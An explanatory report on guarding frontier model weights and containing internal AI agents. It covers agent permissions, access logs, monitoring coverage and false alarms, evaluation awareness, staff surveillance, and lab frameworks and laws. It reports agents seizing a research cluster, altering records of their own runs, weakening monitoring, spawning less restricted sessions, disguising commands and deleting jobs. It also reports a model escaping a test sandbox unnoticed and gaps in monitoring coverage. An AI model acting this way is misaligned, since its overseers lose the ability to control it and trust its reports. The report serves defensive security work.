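Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a frontier model on 20,000 corrected answers about tax law would make it better at tax questions. She asks an agent to train three adapters with different settings and compare them. The limits in this example are invented, but most follow practices that RAND, OpenAI or Anthropic has described.

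| | The agent may | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The approved dataset, the training code, and the logs and scores of its own runs | The weights, other teams' projects or the answers to the final test |
| Write | Files in its own workspace | The dataset, shared code, access logs or the list of approved models |
| Start | Three training jobs and the standard tests, on at most 64 chips for 48 hours | Jobs outside the approved process, or other agents |
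| Send | Scores, charts and a short report to the researcher | Anything to the internet or to another agent's workspace |

The agent never handles the weights. It gives the training service the name of a checkpoint, and the service loads the weights, trains the adapter and puts it in protected storage. The channel for results could be limited to 400 kilobytes per hour, as RAND suggested for human researchers. Over 48 hours that allows about 19 megabytes, which is plenty for charts. The 260-megabyte adapter in the earlier example would take 27 days to send through this channel.

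The cap on chips stops the agent from wasting a lot of money or training something much bigger than the researcher intended. It does little to stop a small, harmful change. Ten training examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so any cap high enough for the tax experiment would also allow that. Protecting against such a change requires controlling the dataset and what leaves the research environment.

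The researcher approves the plan once, and the three jobs run without further approval. A colleague also has to agree before the agent can change the dataset, start from a helpful-only version or release an adapter for wider use. Reading the weights directly or changing an access rule takes two humans. A large reinforcement-learning run would need more documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any such frontier run continues.

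Suppose the second job crashes and the agent suspects that the checkpoint is damaged. It asks for twice as many chips and for permission to read the weights. The system refuses both requests by default, records them and passes them on. Meanwhile, the agent can start the third job, or stop and report that it couldn't finish. It should lose nothing by stopping, because otherwise it may look for a way around the refusal.

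The researcher can grant the chips herself if her team has the budget, and the grant ends with the task. The request to read the weights goes to the two approvers, who should ask what the agent is trying to find out. In this case, the training service can check whether the checkpoint has changed by recomputing its fingerprint and comparing it with the recorded one, without showing the agent the weights. If the agent repeats a refused request in different words or tries another route, the system should pause it until a person has reviewed the requests. When the task ends, its credentials expire and the system deletes the workspace but keeps the record.

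### Deriving permissions from the work

A lab could decide what goes into a table like that one by working backward from an AI system's mistakes. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest this method for defense and intelligence agencies in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*.

The agency first tests the system on multiple-choice questions modeled on its real work. For each wrong answer the system chooses, staff list the permissions it would need to carry that answer out. They then compare this list with what the right answer requires:

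permissions to remove = (needed for wrong answers) − (needed for the right answer)

In one example, an AI assistant has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines have classification markings. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The assistant should propose markings for the unmarked lines, leave those lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst that a person has to confirm the markings. It would be wrong to quietly mark all the unmarked lines top secret, to quietly mark them all unclassified, or to summarize them without markings. Either of the last two could give the analyst top-secret material.

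The assistant starts with ten permissions. Pistillo and colleagues remove its permission to write markings into the notes and its permission to draw summaries from unmarked lines. It can then no longer give any of the wrong answers, but it can still give the right one. They could arguably also have removed its permission to save edited documents, which isn't much use to an assistant that can no longer edit them.

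In the tax experiment, an agent might wrongly copy the checkpoint into the workspace to debug it, train on the test questions, or start a second agent when the budget runs out. Removing the permissions that only these actions require would produce much of the table's right-hand column.

The method can't remove a permission that the agent also needs to do its task correctly. In the classification example, the assistant can still read top-secret documents and send summaries to the analyst, so a careless summary could still leak something. The permission that lets the tax agent report a true score also lets it report a false one. The method also can't find misuse that nobody included in the test. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other by writing files to the package store. An agent that only installs software presumably doesn't need to write there, but someone would have had to think of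 this misuse to include it in the test.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and incomplete, and that models may recognize them as tests. Their method is promising, but they illustrate it with a single question and don't try it on a real model.

A lab could also choose an agent's permissions by running its task 100 times in a sealed environment with generous permissions, then keeping only those that the successful runs used. If one run in a hundred needs some unusual permission, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 runs would need it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The agent would then have to ask for it later, which is tolerable if requests are rare and easy to make.

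### How the limits erode

Permissions tend to accumulate, because people ask for more when a job fails and seldom ask for less when it succeeds. The risk grows faster than the number of permissions, because permissions can be dangerous in combination. Reading private data and posting to a public page may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the data. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time won't notice the dangerous combinations. Starting every task from a short standard list avoids most of the problem. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reduced standing access in 2026.

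Agents can also get around their limits by creating other agents. In the same replayed tasks, OpenAI found that an agent had started another session of its coding tool with looser settings, although it could have done the job without them. A new agent should get no more permissions than its creator has, share the creator's budget and stop when the creator stops. Without a shared budget, an agent with a cap of 64 chips could start nine others with the same cap, and the group would control 640. Groups can also be much larger than ten agents. OpenAI used 10,000 together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

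The lab can enforce these rules at the service that runs the model, because every agent gets its output from there. OpenAI's halt system does this, and Anthropic is building controls at the same point to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The rules are hard to enforce if each program has to declare the agents it starts, because some programs won't.

The most ordinary failure is a misconfigured sandbox. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found that models had exploited various misconfigured sandboxes without compromising outside systems, but it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox software itself. Anthropic conceded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger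 sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the limits cost

The clearest measurement is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring a model's work takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as producing it, though this varies widely between jobs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported this as an extra 20 percent on "aspects of training", which could easily be misread as a fifth of the company's whole computing budget. If producing output takes up half of a training run's computing, monitoring adds 10 percent to the run. The estimate doesn't cover the overhead of isolation.

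OpenAI has also lost substantial working time to pauses. Right after the July attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Together, these last two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, for work affected by both. According to EconoTimes, the company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

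In a push that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished the work by early summer. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks after the incidents, and some were still paused at the end of August.

Much of this burden came from adding controls to systems that were already running. It should be smaller for a lab that designs its next cluster with these limits, though the lab will still have to keep testing them.

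Neither company says in its account how much the new limits slow agents' research. Waiting for human approval could easily be the largest part of the delay. Agents work around the clock, so their requests can arrive at any time. If approvers work eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, and answer instantly during those hours, a request made at a random time will wait about 15 hours on average, mostly because of weekends. Approvers in three time zones could cover every hour from Monday to Friday and cut the average to about 7 hours.

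An agent can do other work while it waits for approval, but reserved chips sit idle. At $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips waiting 15 hours would waste about $2,900. A lab can avoid most of that waste by reserving the chips only after the agent has asked for every approval it expects to need.

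## Access logs and monitoring

Even a lab that tightly limits permissions must let some people and agents use the weights. An access log records who or what used a sensitive system, when, and what they did there. The log doesn't prevent misuse by itself, so the lab also needs a person or an automated system to check it in time to intervene. Google, for example, logged file transfers throughout the 19 months in which Linwei Ding's uploads went unnoticed.

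### What a useful record contains

At SL1, RAND's lowest security level, the log only has to record which account accessed the weights and when. That gives an investigator a list of suspects after a theft, but it doesn't distinguish a theft from a training job, since both begin by reading the same file. A more useful record has seven parts, illustrated here with examples from the tax experiment described earlier, in which an agent asks a service to train an adapter.

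| Part | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The training service, acting for one agent, acting for the researcher | Who started the chain of requests |
| Human or agent | An agent, with the model's version | Whether to question a person or read a transcript |
| Action | Read | Whether to suspect theft or tampering |
| Files | The checkpoint's name, fingerprint and size | Which model is at risk, and how much of it |
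| Approval | The approved plan, its approver and its expiry date | Whether the action matched the stated reason |
| Time | 14:02 to 14:09 | What else happened in those minutes |
| Destination | Eight machines in the training cluster | Whether the data stayed where it belonged |

The log should also include refused requests. The tax agent never got permission to read the weights, but a reviewer would want to know if it had asked six times.

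The storage system that releases the file should write the record, because a program that reports its own actions can leave some out or misdescribe them. In the July attack, agents sometimes made it look as if they had run a different command.

Ten million such records, at one kilobyte each, take up only 10 gigabytes, so a lab can afford to keep them for years. It should do so, because an investigator with only the last 30 days of records would have caught Xuechen Li's alleged copying at xAI but missed Ding's first uploads, which happened a year and a half before those records would have begun. Full transcripts of agents' work take up far more space and contain much more private information, so a lab might reasonably delete them sooner.

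### Protecting the log from the people in it

An administrator who can edit the log can copy the weights and then erase the evidence. The usual remedy is to give the log its own administrators, who can't open the weights, and to keep the weights' administrators from changing the log. An administrator would then need an accomplice to steal the weights without leaving a trace. The two groups also need separate passwords and keys. When agents took over OpenAI's research cluster in July, the secrets they read included some for the security monitoring tool.

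Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. A lab can make tampering evident by chaining the records together with fingerprints:

*h*ₙ = *H*(recordₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* computes each fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it, so changing record 500 changes every fingerprint from 500 onward. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute them all in moments, so the chain reveals tampering only if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint for comparison. If the lab sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed.

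At SL4, RAND recommends using hardware to protect the logs. One way is to send records over a cable that carries data in only one direction, to a machine that doesn't allow remote logins. Even an intruder with every password in the company would then need physical access to that machine to alter the stored records.

Monitoring only works if the logs are written. The setting that left Anthropic's feedback platforms without biological filters for 11 months also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. Refusing access to the weights whenever logging fails is safer, but a logging outage then stops work. A lab can also set an alarm for when a busy system suddenly stops recording activity, since that is suspicious.

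Labs now have to protect their logs from AI agents too. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. The agents' reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

### Stopping an action or finding it later

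Engineers can remove a malicious code change or restore an altered checkpoint from a good copy if they have one, but they can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. A monitor that detects the theft the next morning is therefore mainly useful for a police investigation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this distinction between reversible and irreversible threats, and it lists weight security among "blocking interventions", separately from monitoring that reviews actions afterwards.

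Detection can still stop a theft that is under way. The amount lost is

data lost = transfer rate × (time to notice + time to respond)

Suppose a lab is willing to lose at most 1 gigabyte of a one-terabyte model. The delay then determines how fast it can safely let data leave:

| Delay | Example | Fastest safe transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's halt system, after someone decides to stop a job | 29 MB per second |
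| 30 minutes | OpenAI's review of its coding agents | 560 KB per second |
| 5.5 hours | First alert to first shutdowns at OpenAI on July 19 | 50 KB per second |
| 17 days | xAI's discovery of the alleged copying | 0.7 KB per second |

A half-hour review is quick by the standards of corporate security, but without an egress limit a thief could finish copying before it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to study delays in stopping an AI agent at a generic frontier lab. They describe how a correct order to stop an agent can come too late because the warning sits in a queue before it reaches anyone, or because the person who sees it has to wait for the organization's decision procedure. They also found that labs' published frameworks name someone who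 can expand a model's internal deployment early, before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it, though such a person may well exist without appearing in public documents. If theft of weights is suspected, the engineer on call should be able to stop the transfer and explain later, since the weights could be stolen during a delay, while a mistaken halt would only set back some work.

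The 2026 incidents moved several organizations toward monitoring that can intervene immediately. After its own test led to attacks on real targets, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had added real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have a monitor watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must be given the limits of the exercise, and it should end the exercise and alert a person if the model exceeds them.

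### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab records 10 million events a month and one in 100,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Events | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%

The detector is very accurate, but more than 99 in 100 of its alerts are false because real incidents are so rare. Most of the employees flagged in the earlier example were innocent for the same reason. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten people. An analyst who checks 100 alerts has a 39 percent chance of finding no real ones, and may then check later alerts less carefully.

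Anthropic has had a similar problem with the automated monitors it uses to find training tasks that a model could solve by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss.

Reducing false alerts raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more malicious events does. A detector that caught all 100 malicious events would raise that share only to 0.99 percent, while one that wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless events would raise it to 8.7 percent. A lab can also run a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second check passes 90 percent of the real alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, people receive about 186 alerts a month, and 46 percent of them are real, but the lab misses 14 or 15 malicious events instead of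 five. The second check also has to use different evidence, or it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Much of the monitoring of model weights can rely on simple rules. Every read of the weights should have a matching approval, so a read without one deserves immediate attention and should rarely be a false alarm. A lab can also store a decoy checkpoint that no job uses and treat any attempt to open it as suspicious, since nobody has a good reason to do so.

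Neither rule catches someone who abuses a genuine approval. Anomaly detection might catch them, by learning what is normal for an account and flagging departures from it. If an engineer usually reads 20 gigabytes a day and one day reads 400, someone should investigate. This works less well for agents, whose activity changes completely from one task to the next. It seems better to compare an agent's activity with its approved plan. The tax agent was supposed to start three training jobs on at most 64 chips, so a fourth job is an anomaly regardless of what other agents do.

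Detection is also more likely when a theft involves many steps. If a theft creates ten suspicious events and a very cautious detector has a 30 percent chance of catching each, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. That assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic, because a thief who gets past the detector once will probably use the same method again.

False alarms matter less when the response is automatic. A blocking classifier with the same 0.1 percent error rate would wrongly stop an agent twice in 2,000 harmless actions. The agent could usually do the step another way or ask for help, without taking ten minutes of an analyst's time. The lab would still have to watch for agents that try to get around the block.

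### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. As Carlucci and colleagues summarize it, the system covers about 99.9 percent of those agents' traffic. One of the company's most capable reasoning models reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Over five months the system produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations, about six or seven a day, which is few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

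The remaining 0.1 percent is a minor gap if it is random, but a serious one if an insider can choose to be in it. The figure also applies only to coding agents, and the July attack on Hugging Face began in a benchmark. High coverage of everyday programming does not establish that anyone monitored benchmarks as closely.

Anthropic's coverage varies much more with the type of use. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the shares of internal traffic that its two monitors checked after the fact:

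| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent programs | The model's output | All |
| Other extended reasoning that involved tools | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact tool use by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involved tools | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

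A second stage removed false positives and passed about 50 cases a week to researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to disable it, which it described only in the unredacted version. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at a rate of 0.2 percent.

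A monitor that reads a random 25 percent of exchanges has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten bad ones. If it reads only 0.2 percent, it has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of 100 bad exchanges, and it would still have to recognize that exchange as bad. Light sampling is therefore a decent way to learn about behavior that a model shows constantly, but a poor way to catch a single theft.

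Anthropic wasn't recording the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it because there is no monitoring record. The company widened its monitoring after the July incidents and is also recording more of what happens on its machines.

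The May 2026 version of Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target date of January 1, 2027, for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development activities and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. Anthropic also wants the records to help it verify that no person or model has manipulated training.

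Such records would have been enough to answer the question about the deleted jobs. They would not by themselves produce faster warnings, since a lab can record everything and still check only a sample. Much also depends on what counts as "critical", because the agent was doing ordinary work before it deleted the jobs.

### When a model suspects a test

Monitoring an agent depends partly on the agent writing down what it is doing. In AISI's December paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

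One of these properties is that models have needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems. AISI measured this by giving models mathematics problems to solve without written working. Until recently, the hardest they could solve would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

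AISI also asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps, which suggests that strong barriers make escapes easier to detect as well as harder to carry out.

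Such results are hard to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in nearly every run of the AISI test mentioned earlier. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

Anthropic tries to measure whether a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested by examining its internal activity for signs that the suspicion affected a specific choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. If the model suspects a test just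 as often during real work, its good behavior may well continue there. The danger comes from a difference between tests and real work, which a lab could look for by repeating real tasks with and without signs of a test.

A lab can't assume that a monitor's catch rate in tests will hold in real use. It should give the monitor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation, such as storage and network records. The lab also has to avoid training the model to hide things. In the spring, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because a model could learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of being accurate. Anthropic later added a classifier to training, modified so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it.

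AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### How monitoring gets weaker

A monitoring system can also deteriorate without any model trying to evade it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant one exception after another, remove rules that have never caught anything, and review a growing volume of agents' work with the same number of people. Each decision can be sensible, but alert fatigue and the wish to work faster encourage all of them, so several safeguards may weaken together. A new model can make monitoring less effective more suddenly, because the lab tuned its monitor to the old one.

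The evidence comes from public documents and doesn't confirm that any of this happens at a particular lab. Still, removing rules that never catch anything would be an especially easy mistake to make with weights. Theft is so rare that a working rule and a broken one might both go years without producing an alert. The lab can tell them apart only by staging a harmless theft and checking whether the rule produces one.

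Outsiders can help test monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several that the company hadn't known about. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of them.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, and the number and age of exceptions. The age of exceptions is probably the easiest to act on. A temporary exception that is 14 months old usually has no owner, and someone can remove it and see whether anyone objects.

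### Surveillance of staff

Comprehensive records of AI development also record the developers' own behavior in detail, even if the lab intends to monitor only its agents. An agent's transcript contains everything its user typed, including half-formed ideas, mistakes and complaints about managers. The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder, draws partly on what he asked the company's internal tools. Many innocent employees also ask these tools questions they would not want an investigator to read.

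Research on workplace monitoring gives some reason for caution. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. It was associated with slightly higher stress and slightly lower job satisfaction. Chase Thiel and colleagues found that monitored employees could be more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. These studies mostly examined watching how people work, not recording who opens a dangerous file, so they are stronger evidence against reading everyone's messages than against logging access to weights.

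The law also varies by country. American employers can monitor work accounts fairly freely. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It said courts should consider whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Several frontier labs have European offices, so a single worldwide monitoring system may have to meet the stricter standard.

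A lab can make monitoring less intrusive by tracking systems instead of people. Anyone who opens a checkpoint would leave a detailed record, whatever their job or nationality, while someone who never accesses the weights would leave very little. The lab should tell staff in advance what it records and how long it keeps the records. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time employees, so they can read about its plans for monitoring them.

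AI reviewers can search everyone's records without a person reading them, which is less embarrassing for the people concerned but removes the work that used to keep such searches rare. A lab could have the AI replace names with codes and require two people to agree before anyone sees whose record it is. The lab also needs a log of those requests that the security team can't edit. The log would discourage managers from looking up employees they dislike, and it might reveal a thief on the security team who keeps checking whether anyone has noticed the theft.

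## Company commitments, laws and outside checks

People outside a lab can't read its access logs or test its approval system, so they have to rely on what the company promises, what the law makes it disclose, and what auditors report. Companies seem to have written most of their promises with outside hackers in mind, and the promises are vaguer, or have exceptions, for theft by insiders.

### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

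Anthropic has published more about insiders than most of its rivals, including which ones it did not promise to stop. Its main safety document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, alongside criminal gangs and corporate spies.

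A footnote then excluded the employees who matter most for weight security, the "sophisticated" insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. They differ from "basic" insiders in access, not skill, so a trained spy in the marketing department would be a basic insider.

The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. In October 2024, it had published non-binding security plans that included a structured insider-threat program, simulated insider attacks and fake model weights to lure intruders. Anthropic may well have carried out those plans, since the footnote limited only what it promised to achieve.

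Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The second was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried mainly that such AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing weights.

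The reason about sabotage is sound, though limited. The reason about weapons is weaker because it considers how many people might steal the weights, not how many could end up with a copy. A single employee could give everyone a model without safeguards by posting the weights online, and Anthropic couldn't undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Few employees would want to do this, but that is true of every insider threat.

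### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic also runs its models in other companies' data centers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the organization behind LessWrong, argued on the site that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy of protecting the weights from corporate espionage teams. A model is no safer than the data centers that hold it, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop a cloud company whose leaders decided to copy the weights from its own machines.

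Whether the policy covered this case depends on who counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", which most naturally means Anthropic's own staff. If so, a cloud provider's technicians are outsiders, and a corporate spying operation that used them would be in scope. But the footnote's definition mentions only "an insider" with access to systems that process weights, and a technician who services those systems could fit it. An executive fits less well, since they may have no access themselves but be able to order someone who does to use it.

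Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

Clinton's answer rules out a weaker standard for the cloud, but it doesn't settle which people at a cloud provider the standard was supposed to stop. If cloud staff and the executives who direct them are all exempt as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could keep its promise without being able to resist a hostile provider. If they aren't, Anthropic promised something very hard, because confidential computing still has trouble with attackers who can physically open the machine. The dispute is only about the promise, and Habryka did not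 claim that any cloud company had tried to take the weights.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the list of attackers. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

Its language on insiders is much stronger. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would not get much help in causing a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO", and the developer would have to consider unauthorized changes to models as well as theft. This is close to what critics of the 2025 footnote wanted.

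But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. It also applies only if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

Anthropic's own plan for that point is more modest. The "eyes on everything" logging described earlier could catch an employee copying weights, but the company doesn't promise to make copying impossible. Below the threshold, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The text no longer excludes sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic hasn't committed to stopping them.

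Version 3.4 is also relevant to the cloud dispute. It recommends roughly RAND's SL4 for the most capable models, but adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A company could then exclude a cloud provider in the same regime from its threat model, which would settle the dispute by assuming that the provider is not a threat.

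Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that if one company pauses to meet a strict standard, it may just hand the lead to less careful ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Still, an employee or a journalist could have held Anthropic to the 2025 standard, including its footnote, more easily than to a recommendation.

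### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for layered security, least-privilege access and independent security audits once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It doesn't specify which insiders the controls should stop and which they needn't. It is more specific about AI systems, listing arguments the company could make that a misaligned model would be unable to cause severe harm, for instance because people oversee it reliably. When OpenAI announced changes after the 2026 incidents, it likewise described in detail how it isolates and halts models but said much less about its engineers.

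Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. Because RAND's SL2 leaves out insiders, Google's recommendation covers disgruntled employees only for models that could speed up or automate AI research, not for those that could help someone make a weapon.

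Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, would restrict access to a "high" risk model to a core research team and access to a "critical" one to a small number of experts, with protections against hacking and exfiltration. Limiting the number of people with access helps defend against insiders, as the example of 100 and 20 people showed, but Meta gives no numbers. At the critical level, it also commits to the protections only as far as they are technically feasible and commercially practicable.

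xAI's August 2025 framework aims for security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. An engineer about to join a competitor is a motivated non-state actor, so the promise would seem to include him. xAI published it less than a month after Xuechen Li allegedly copied its files.

These documents are hard to rank. Google's SL4 comes closest to promising protection against an employee working for a foreign state, but it is a recommendation, and it applies to models more capable than those Google had when it wrote the framework. A company that writes little about insiders may also protect its weights better than one that writes a lot. Anthropic drew criticism partly because its definitions were precise enough for people to find the gap.

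### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Laws have begun to make some of these commitments mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

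That phrase covers theft, tampering and insiders. "Unreleased" seems to describe the weights, so it should include those of a model that the company sells as a service while keeping the weights private. It is less clear whether an AI agent is an "internal party". But the framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and this requirement does cover agents.

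SB 53 does not set a level of security. The developer writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises little is therefore easily in compliance, and one that makes an ambitious promise takes on a legal risk. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. (Anthropic keeps its responses to such laws in documents separate from its scaling policy, so it can be more ambitious in one than in the other.)

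California's reporting rule requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights, or their theft or alteration, counts only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a model to a foreign government, the lab would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

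New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including on model weights. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, at $3 million.

The European Union's rules go further on insiders. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist, including insiders. The code calls for background checks on people who could get read or write access to unreleased weights, and it treats a model that copies itself or sabotages work as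 an insider threat.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insiders | Yes, as "internal parties" | Yes, in similar terms | Yes, with background checks |
| Tampering | Yes, as "modification" | Yes, in similar terms | Yes, as sabotage |
| AI agents | Through duties on internal use | Through duties on internal use | Yes, as a kind of insider threat |
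| Must report a theft of weights that injures nobody | No | Apparently not | Yes, within five days |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still binds it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

The five-day rule is probably the most useful of these duties for weight security, since a lab might otherwise keep a theft secret. But the report goes to regulators, so the public might still not learn of the theft, and a lab can report only the thefts it notices.

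### The White House accord

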